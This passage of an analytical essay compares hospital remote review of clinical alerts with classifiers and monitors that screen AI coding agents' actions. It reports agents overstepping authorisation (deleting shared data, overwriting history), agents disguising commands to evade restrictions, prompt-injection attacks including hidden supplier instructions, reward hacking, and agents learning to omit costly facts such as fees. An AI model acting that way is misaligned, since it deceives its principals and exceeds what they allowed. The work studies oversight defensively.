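After the phone call, the physician also had to tell the residents and bedside nurses, and one physician described tracking them down as a burden. The RRT nurses originally followed up on unfinished treatment through the department's charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurses. Duke soon had the RRT nurses phone the bedside nurse directly, because that nurse would give the antibiotics.

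Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, had more trouble getting any response to alerts. It introduced a system called DETECT, in which staff enter a child's vital signs on a handheld device and the software alerts nurses and doctors elsewhere in the building. For *Health professionals' initial experiences and perceptions of the acceptability of a whole-hospital*, Carter, Saron and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 nurses and two doctors by telephone between February 2020 and February 2021. Half recorded vital signs and half responded to alerts. The hospital required staff to record readings on the device but did not require doctors to answer the alerts.

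According to the interviewees, many doctors stopped using the system. Ward nurses would send a concern, wait anxiously and then page the doctor as before, so they had two tasks instead of one. Some went straight to the pager, because speaking to the doctor was the only way to be sure the message had arrived. The account is rather one-sided, since only two doctors took part and the researchers heard nothing directly from those who had stopped using the system. The pandemic also caused some of the disruption.

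Remote heart monitoring has the same weak point. Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, a teaching case for the US patient safety agency, stress the errors that can occur when monitoring is remote. They recommend closed-loop communication, in which the person who gets a message confirms it to the sender. Kaiser's remote nurses also check the chart afterwards to see whether anyone responded. The Duke and Liverpool interviews suggest that this check may be as useful as the review before the call, though neither study measured its effect.

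### Reassurance from a second pair of eyes

Staff who disliked the interruptions or extra devices could still find the backup comforting. A newly qualified nurse at Alder Hey described pressing a button when she was worried about a child and getting a phone call from a doctor who had seen the alert. Members of the hospital's acute care team said they now phoned wards about sick children they would previously have found only by walking round.

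One responder at Alder Hey said the process felt "distant from your nursing care". This is weak evidence about nurses at another site, because it is a single comment from someone who worked in the same hospital and could go to the child. A doctor in the study found a page from a nurse more accurate than an automatic alert, because some children with long-term illnesses always have abnormal readings and their nurses know this. A remote reviewer could learn the same thing from good notes, but would have to look for it each time.

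Patients also seem to like being monitored, up to a point. Edwards, Edmundson and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time*, interviewed 12 patients and eight staff on a 19-bed surgical ward in England. The patients wore wireless sensors that sent readings to a screen at the nurses' station. Patients said the monitoring made them feel safer when nobody was in the room. Nurses used the screen to decide whom to see first, and one staff member thought an alarm had probably saved a patient from a fall. Both groups insisted that the screen should not replace bedside visits.

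The people watching that screen were a few steps away and knew the patients, so an off-site team might be less reassuring. None of these studies examined whether staff or patients had relaxed too much because someone else was watching.

### The objections of nurses' organisations

The programmes themselves describe remote review as a way to protect bedside staff. Kaiser says it spares them unnecessary interruptions, and Cleveland Clinic emphasises that its technicians work away from ward distractions. Sandhu and colleagues credit Duke's nurses with reducing alarm fatigue by screening patients first.

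*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the opposite experience. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. While she is checking one patient, a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns tells her to go to another who might fall. Later she corrects AI-written summaries of patients' charts. By the end of her shift she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

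Susan is an illustrative example rather than measured evidence, and the three products that Wells and Park study in depth are for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. Still, her interruption is plausible and compatible with Kaiser's claim, because Kaiser's remote nurse calls an RRT nurse who has no regular patients, whereas Susan gets the message while she is with someone else. A remote team can reduce interruptions for one group of staff by interrupting another group instead. At Cleveland, ward nurses received most of the 17 notifications a day.

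Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) similarly argues that nurses carry the risk when alerts are wrong. A remote reviewer might reduce that risk by catching the mistake, but she would also be another person who saw the alert, which could make responsibility even less clear.

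In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), apparently conducted by the union National Nurses United, 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Of all respondents, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. A union that campaigns on AI may hear more from dissatisfied members, so these percentages may not hold for all nurses. The complaint about changing scores is also an argument for human review, provided that the reviewer can overrule the software and bedside nurses can overrule the reviewer.

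Several of the unions' other complaints concern alerts that nobody reviews. In the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a cancer nurse in Sacramento describes so many false alarms that she can hardly tell which are accurate. A remote nurse might have stopped most of them. Michelle Collins, a nursing dean, points out in the same article that software misses things like smells and facial expressions. A remote nurse with only a chart misses them too. Collins still thinks it would be foolish to reject the software altogether.

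404 Media quotes Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a co-president of the California Nurses Association, accusing Kaiser of using AI to increase profits at the expense of patient care. She wanted workers and unions to be involved in every stage of developing such tools. Her statement is about Kaiser's use of AI in general and includes no evidence that remote review harmed anyone. Duke's experience gives some support to her demand for involvement, because nurses and physicians there found problems with the calls that the designers had not foreseen.

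National Nurses United's main alternative is to hire more nurses. In Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, the union cites research linking lower patient-to-nurse ratios with lower mortality and calls for a federal minimum staffing law. Kaiser's programme partly did what the union asks by adding rapid response team (RRT) nurses. If those nurses produced most of the benefit, the union has a good case that the money for the remote team would be better spent on bedside nurses. A health system could test this by giving some hospitals a remote reviewer and others the same number of extra nursing hours on the wards.

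## Reviewers between AI agents and their principals

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to update an old web application. On cautious settings, the agent asks her permission before running each command. The first two requests are to list some files and run the tests. By the fortieth, she is reading her email while she clicks "approve". The forty-first request is to delete a database that her colleagues use. As the agent's principal, she can refuse, but she approves the deletion without reading the request.

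Software developers call this approval fatigue, and it closely resembles alert fatigue on a hospital ward. Most published measurements come from coding agents, for which two companies have put an automated reviewer between the agent and the user.

### Users who approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which appeared by late March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

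An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which part of their behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

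The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk. But each tester was certain to get a dangerous request, while a programmer at work may go for weeks without one. The laboratory studies of rare targets suggest that this rarity would make the programmer worse at spotting one when it came.

Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans come less often and tell the user more. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate suggests that they read plans but doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones.

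Many users have found ways to avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Most of these rules approved any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits inside OpenAI with its coding agent, Codex. For many users, an automated reviewer therefore checks actions that previously went unreviewed.

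People can still supervise an AI agent after they stop approving each step. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code in a February 2026 article, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to a summary by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. They seem to stop checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, so the study can't show whether these users interrupted at the right moments.

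### How the automated reviewers work

Anthropic calls its reviewer auto mode. It began as an option and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. An action goes through up to three tiers before it runs.

1. The software immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, along with narrow types of action that the user has already approved.
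2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can see and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including most commands and anything that reaches the internet, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material and makes the final decision.

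In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block such an action because the job might belong to someone else. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. The user finds out only if the agent asks her, or after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

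Codex has a similar reviewer, Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files and run local commands. To do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to a website, it has to ask. A second AI agent answers in place of the user, after considering what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, only the reviewer changes, while the sandbox and the rules about when to ask stay the same.

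Both systems filter requests, but they have more authority than a nurse who filters alerts. Requests the reviewer approves go ahead without the principal seeing them, and those it refuses usually go back to the agent. Neither company has published a test of a relaying reviewer, which would add a short explanation of what each command would do and why it might be dangerous. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people might pay more attention to requests that include more information.

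### Fewer interruptions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but Auto-review handled them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Cutting interruptions from 720 to three is a 240-fold reduction, close to the company's general estimate of about 200-fold.

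The workload stayed low partly because of the sandbox. If users had had to approve every action, there would have been 10,000 requests. The sandbox, a simple technical boundary, removed 93% of them before any model evaluated them.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also found that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). The reviewer may not have caused all of that increase, because early adopters may already have been more productive.

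None of these figures measures whether principals make better decisions. A programmer who gets three requests a week might read each one carefully, or she might have forgotten what to look for. The companies could find out by repeating the experiment with planted commands on users who rarely get requests.

Some of an agent's questions to its user are also worth keeping. On very complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as the user interrupts it. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the most common reason for these stops, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. A reviewer that knows what is dangerous may still not know which of two designs the user would prefer.

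### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic tested both stages of its classifier on real actions from its own employees' sessions and on simulated attempts to leak private data.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 simulated attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

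The second stage has the same role as a remote nurse who filters alerts from a score. It cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had blocked, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the simulated leaks. No hospital programme has published equivalent figures. The 17% figure is much less certain than the rest because it comes from 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

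All 52 dangerous actions were "overeager", meaning the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

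A false alarm rate of 0.4% can still mean that most refusals are mistaken. Suppose, as a guess, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so only one refusal in six would be correct. Mistaken refusals matter less than false alarms on a ward, because the agent usually only has to try once more and no nurse has to go to a bedside.

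Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's Auto-review refused 90.3% of simulated overeager actions and approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. The company treats the second figure as a measure of convenience. It shouldn't be read as a measure of accuracy, because if users approve nearly everything, some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may have been dangerous commands that a tired user let through.

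#### A much less favourable test

An outside test found far more misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios in which researchers varied factors such as how many objects an action could affect and how risky the setting was. A stronger Claude model, with human checks, judged whether each of 253 actions by Claude Code in auto mode exceeded the agent's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 excessive actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%).

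Many of the misses happened because the classifier never saw the action. Among the 160 actions that reached the third tier, the miss rate was 70%. The published rates imply that 91 of these actions were excessive and that the classifier allowed 64 of those 91. The other 51 missed actions must have passed through the first two tiers, where the software allows actions automatically. An edit to a project file can also do harm, for example if the file controls a system that other people use.

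The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Anthropic's 17% came from a different kind of sample, 52 actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards. That sample leaves out actions nobody noticed, so 17% is probably too low, though it is impossible to say by how much.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. These commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than an overeager action that looks like part of the task. Anthropic also compared its classifier with people who were clicking through requests. In March it had said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended human review for high-stakes changes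 to systems in use.

### Fewer harmful actions

Only one of these comparisons measured harm in real use. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, rating how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database.

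The direction agrees with the experiment, but the comparison is weak. It covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because they ran longer, the percentage would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same. A rate of harmful actions per 1,000 sessions or per 1,000 hours of work would be more convincing. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different tasks.

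A second comparison tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to make an agent work against its user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in Codex, 19.0% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access to the computer and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the reviewer. Shortly before Anthropic published the results, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

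With Claude models, no attack succeeded in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded, so almost all of the protection came from the models themselves.

### Human review of flagged activity

Auto mode and Auto-review decide before an action happens. OpenAI also monitors its internal agents and passes suspicious cases to people. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post, describes an early version of this system. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read 99.9% of the conversations between OpenAI's staff and their coding agents, including the agents' written reasoning and every action they took. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

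LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered alerts at the highest level. OpenAI's safety and security teams investigated this manageable number of cases. These reviewers act for the company, which is one of the agent's principals, rather than for the employee who gave the agent its task. That employee might never have noticed the problem, or might have been pleased that the agent had found a way around a restriction.

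By October the system had more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated ones, followed by a human response:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.
- A reviewer based on a language model.
- An investigative agent.
- An automated investigation.

The order suggests that each layer examines fewer cases in more depth than the one before, like the two stages of Anthropic's classifier. People are meant to step in before an incident gets worse. Outside testers found several new weaknesses in the version that OpenAI was using in July (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

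Most of what OpenAI published in March concerns what the monitor found, including agents disguising commands to get past restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. According to a reader's comment on the March post, the monitor also flagged everything that employees reported independently. The same reader points out that this is a weak test, because employees can report only what they notice. Estimating how much the monitor missed would require reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. The published counts also can't show whether agents did less harm, or whether the human reviewers made good decisions about the cases they got.

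### Which cases to hand to a person

Both companies use fixed rules to decide when a person should take over, such as after three refusals in a row. Researchers have worked on the general problem for much longer. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed when pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, should decline to answer. The best rule was to decline whenever the probability of a mistake was above a fixed level, which depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with a refusal.

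Chow's rule takes no account of whether the person will do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in 2018 with "learning to defer", in which a system learns from past cases where a particular decision-maker is strong or weak. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag developed a training method with firmer mathematical support. If all mistakes are equally bad, the principle is to hand over a case when:

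P(system is wrong) − P(person is wrong) > c

Here c is the harm of interrupting the person, on a scale where a mistake counts as 1. If she has time for only ten cases a day, the system should rank all cases by the left-hand side and give her the top ten.

Suppose an agent is unsure about two actions. It has a 10% chance of being wrong about deleting a folder, but the user would recognise the folder and be wrong only 1% of the time. It has a 20% chance of being wrong about a network setting, which the user doesn't understand either, so she would be wrong 18% of the time. Under Chow's rule, the agent would ask her about the network setting, where it is more likely to be wrong. Under learning to defer, it would ask her about the folder, because her answer there reduces the chance of a mistake by nine percentage points instead of two.

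The simplest versions of this theory treat the person's accuracy as fixed, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that it isn't. Its testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 requests. A system that follows the formula should therefore count part of that decline against each early request. It should also estimate the person's accuracy from her performance at the end of a long day, which may be hard if nobody records her mistakes.

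#### Reducing the load on human auditors

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that forecast energy demand, tested how an AI reviewer affects the number of alerts that people must check. The reviewer, a language model, read the systems' logs and decided which periods to report to human auditors. It worked in several stages, was given a few worked examples, and had to cite the log entries behind each report. The software withheld citations that did not match the log.

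The test included 18 periods with an attack and 180 without. The full reviewer found 14 attacks with five false alerts. The same kind of model reading the logs in a single pass found 13 attacks with 16 false alerts, and a set of fixed rules found 11 attacks with eight false alerts. The one-attack difference between the two AI reviewers could easily be chance, so the full reviewer's main benefit over the single pass was that auditors had 11 fewer false alerts to read.

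Attacks occurred in 9% of the test periods and would presumably be much rarer in practice. If one period in 1,000 contained an attack, then at the same accuracy the full reviewer would raise about 37 alerts for each attack it found, and the single pass would raise about 124. The full reviewer would still cut the auditors' workload by more than two thirds, but most of the alerts they read would again be false.

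The study used the number of false alerts as a proxy for the auditors' workload. It did not limit the auditors' time or test whether they made better decisions with fewer reports, so it measured only the reduction in interruptions. The number of attacks found also differs from the number stopped, because a person has to validate each report before anyone acts on it.

A highly sensitive detector can still give reviewers too many alarms to check. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models searched the logs of other AI agents for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it. At best, the models caught about 98% of cases, with about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real ones. Two in five alarms were true, compared with about one in ten at Kaiser. But Kaiser's remote nurses get 44 alerts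 a day, and a company that runs agents constantly could get thousands. Its reviewers would have to check only a sample or use another filter, which would remove some of the real cases.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

An AI reviewer often comes from the same company as the agent, and is sometimes the same model. If the agent fails to see that an action is dangerous, the reviewer may fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent would recognise and avoid 90% of dangerous actions, and the reviewer would block 90% if tested separately. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% of dangerous actions would get through, but if the reviewer missed half of the actions that the agent had failed to recognise, 5% would.

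Language models tend to make the same mistakes on test questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies.

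In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies suggest that choosing a reviewer from another company would help less than one might hope. However, the studies measured answers and grades, not decisions such as whether an agent should delete a file.

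A reviewer can also repeat a mistake because it believes another agent. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor read records of work that had passed through a chain of agents. It had to say whether anyone was responsible for a defect, and its instructions stated that there might not be one. The auditor blamed someone in 62.6% of cases where the work was sound but an agent in the chain had raised a false alarm, compared with only 40.4% of cases where the work was defective. If no agent had raised an alarm, it almost never found a problem.

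This auditor relayed other agents' opinions more than it checked the work. It rejected over a third of the false alarms, but a human principal who relied on it would have done better to draw no conclusion when it said nothing. A remote nurse who counts the same evidence twice makes a similar mistake.

Anthropic tries to prevent a similar problem by limiting what its classifier can read. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions. The company thinks a shorter record may also be easier to read. But without the tool results, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

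OpenAI gives its internal monitor the full record, including the agent's reasoning. A reader of the March post worried about using the company's latest model to monitor itself. The employee who had posted it replied that the most powerful models should do most of the monitoring for now, but that OpenAI also checks each conversation with several monitors, including older models. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and judging what users wanted. An older model may make different mistakes, but it will probably make more of them. Neither company has published figures on how much a second, different reviewer helps.

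Nor would a tired human necessarily supply the missing independence. Anthropic's figures for the planted commands are detailed enough to work out how the two sets of mistakes overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed apparently looked more harmless to people too. If the testers had checked everything that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, but all the interruptions that auto mode was supposed to remove would have returned. The testers might have done better if they had seen only a few requests or been told what each command would do, but the experiment did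 not test either.

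## How far the hospital case carries over to AI agents

Several writers have compared the oversight of AI agents with hospital medicine. *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads* (tianpan.co, 2026) groups approval prompts with browser security warnings and clinical alarms, all of which people learn to ignore. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) links the supervision of many agents to work on alarm management. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on research into clinical alert fatigue to suggest ways to detect a tired overseer.

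These works mostly take the problem from medicine, but *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) takes a solution, arranging AI agents in tiers modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. A lower tier can escalate a case, and the tier above can reject the escalation and send it back with comments. The system scored 62% on a medical triage test, compared with 57% for the next-best method, and removing the first tier reduced safety the most. However, the test used written cases with known answers, and many of the requests that agents send to their principals have no known correct answer.

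### A purchase that changes the contract

The owner of a small furniture company asks an AI agent to reorder plywood as cheaply as possible. The agent finds a supplier who would save her $2,400 over the next year. But the contract would commit her for 12 months, with a $6,000 fee for leaving early, while she can leave her current supplier at any time. She mentioned only price in her instructions, so the agent stops to ask. A reviewer, either a person or another AI model, gets the question first and has to decide whether the owner needs to know.

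| Kaiser's programme | AI agents | The purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | The agent, or a rule that makes it stop | The agent notices the new terms |
| Alert | Request or question | Whether to switch suppliers and save $2,400 |
| Remote nurse | Reviewer | Reads both contracts and the owner's past messages |
| RRT nurse | Usually nobody | Perhaps a bookkeeper |
| Physician | Principal | The owner |
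| Patient | Whoever bears the result | Also the owner |

The lower rows of the table match less well. Kaiser's remote nurse can call an RRT nurse without disturbing the physician. The owner has nobody in that role, so every request the reviewer passes on interrupts her, and she is the busiest person in the company. Filtering is therefore more valuable to her than to a Kaiser hospital.

Another difference is that Kaiser's software raises alerts but cannot treat anyone, while the agent that raises the question will also place the order. If a remote nurse decides not to call, the patient's doctors and nurses go on treating him as before. But a reviewer who decides not to bother the owner has to answer the question instead, because the agent still needs to know which supplier to use.

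### What carries over

The owner's attention is as scarce as a ward doctor's, especially if she runs several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose purchasing agents all need information from her. Each agent can search old records for the answer, ask her, or work on other parts of its task. The researchers prove that no priority score calculated from one task alone can always identify the question she should answer next.

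In the example, purchase A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. If these are the only two purchases, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a third that only she can resolve, she should answer B first while A's agent searches, because A probably won't need her.

A reviewer who sees every request can work this out, but a single agent can't, because it doesn't know what the others are waiting for. In simulations, the researchers' method of coordinating the agents had average costs 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. The method requires the probability that each search will succeed, which a real reviewer would have to estimate.

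The reviewer also needs information that the sender lacks or has overlooked. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer that screened the questions AI customer-service agents wanted to ask simulated customers. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, but it kept an exact record of what the customer had said. It removed 20% of the questions that a separate AI judge rated least useful and 5% of those rated most useful. Without the record, it removed useful and useless questions alike, and the agents did slightly worse at their tasks.

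A central reviewer can notice patterns too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight of software that reads head scans. Someone follows many cases over time to find problems that no single case reveals, such as bias against one group of patients. If the owner's agents keep asking about contract length, the reviewer can suggest that the owner set a general rule.

Checking what happened after the call should be easier with an AI agent than in a hospital. The reviewer can compare the order the agent placed with the one the owner approved, while a remote nurse has to judge from the chart whether anyone responded. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with the log of its actions, because the two can differ.

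### Agents that learn what gets through

An AI agent's requests might adapt to their reviewer, whereas a patient's blood pressure does not change to suit the nurse reading the chart. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone intending it. Tired overseers tend to approve requests that are fluent and easy to skim, and if a developer trains agents on those approvals, the agents learn to write more requests like that. A message like "same plywood, $2,400 cheaper" might win approval more often than one that explains the exit fee, and agents would gradually stop mentioning the fee.

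This is a prediction, and the size of the effect is unknown. It depends on approvals being used in training, which a developer can avoid, or at least check by auditing a sample of the approvals. Adaptation within a single session is harder to prevent. The reasons Anthropic's auto mode gives for its refusals usually help the agent, but they also reveal what the reviewer looks for.

Outsiders can adapt as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would cause approval fatigue or show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide text on its website instructing AI purchasing agents to describe its contract as standard.

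When agents adapt, a reviewer's measured accuracy goes out of date sooner. A hospital that measures how many true alerts its nurses withhold can expect a similar figure next year if little else changes. A company that tests its reviewer in January may find that the reviewer misses more by June because the agents' requests have changed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and the company would have to keep doing this for as long as it used the agents. It could also have the reviewer read the contract instead of the agent's summary.

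### Waiting for an answer

Kaiser's hospitals have three hours to respond to an alert, and the patient may get worse in that time. By contrast, an agent that stops before acting does no harm while it waits, but its work may not get done. The owner can take a day to think about the contract unless the offer expires or she runs out of plywood before then.

A slow reviewer is less dangerous for an agent's owner than for a ward patient, provided the agent stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause when its request gets no answer. If the agent acts first and a monitor flags the action afterwards, even minutes may be too long. If the agent has already accepted a contract, for example, the owner may have to pay a fee to get out of it. Manheim and Homewood argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that people can supervise a system in real time only if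 they understand it and can step in before the harm occurs.

Delay still costs money, and Wang and colleagues show that this can justify more interruptions. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask at once, because the manager can answer while it works. It can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In one of their examples, the manager's chance of having to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent could withdraw questions. The total cost, including that of interrupting her, still fell slightly because the work finished sooner. A company that judged its reviewer only by how few questions reached the owner would discourage useful early questions.

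### Whose judgement decides

A remote nurse and a physician may disagree about a patient, but they share professional standards and a broad idea of what counts as harm. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), people delegating to other people convey much of what they want through socialisation and conversation, but they have to spell it out in advance for an AI agent. Shared standards have limits even in medicine. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that supervision of nurse practitioners varies widely and depends partly on how doctors see their qualifications.

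Clinicians can write down some of their standards. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that, like the remote nurse, sorts cases by urgency, in this case among remotely monitored patients with chronic illnesses. The agent was instructed not to escalate a case only because the patient had many long-term illnesses or no recent contact with a clinician. No comparable rule could settle whether a furniture maker should accept a 12-month contract, because owners differ on whether the saving is worth giving up the freedom to leave.

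In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) gave AI reviewers three personas and had each sort the same 125 coding-agent actions by risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A reviewer's assumed attitude to risk can therefore change how an action is classified in a large share of difficult cases. The result doesn't measure how much real principals differ, because the personas were instructions to a model and many of the actions were deliberately ambiguous.

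Suppose the reviewer in the purchasing case guesses a 10% chance that the owner will want to leave the new supplier within a year. The expected exit fee is then $600, so switching looks $1,800 better, and the reviewer approves it. But the owner is thinking of moving to a smaller workshop and hasn't told anyone. She would put the chance of leaving at 50%, which raises the expected fee to $3,000, more than the whole saving. The reviewer reasoned soundly but assumed a typical owner's plans instead of hers.

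Zhang and colleagues found a similar mistake in a shopping test. Their reviewer blocked some questions because it mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. When they required the reviewer to base each refusal on evidence, the agents' scores rose by 5.2 points on the three models they tried. The fix did not carry over to another retail test.

The bigger problem in the shopping test was that the agents never asked many of the questions they needed to. Even with no reviewer and no limit on questions, they learned only 31% of the requirements that shoppers would have revealed if asked. A reviewer of proposed questions can do little about this, just as a remote nurse can do little for patients without alerts.

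One way to keep a reviewer from substituting its own judgement is to limit what it may decide. The blog post *How Emergency Medicine Solves the Alignment Problem* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) offers emergency medical technicians as a model. They act on behalf of a medical director and may perform only specific interventions in specific situations. If a case falls outside their protocols, they can call for instructions. Hospitals make a related choice when they decide whether tele-ICU physicians may write orders or only give advice. The owner could similarly let the reviewer approve any order on unchanged terms but require it to tell her about any contract change, however good the price. The reviewer would sometimes interrupt her over a trivial clause, but the rule is easy to understand and change.

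### Other ways to reach the principal

Kaiser's pilot hospitals kept all their usual ways of calling for help, because a patient can be at risk without a high score. According to *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice*, the rapid response team nurses also answered calls from patients and their families. Where such channels exist, a patient can still get help in other ways if a remote nurse wrongly withholds an alert.

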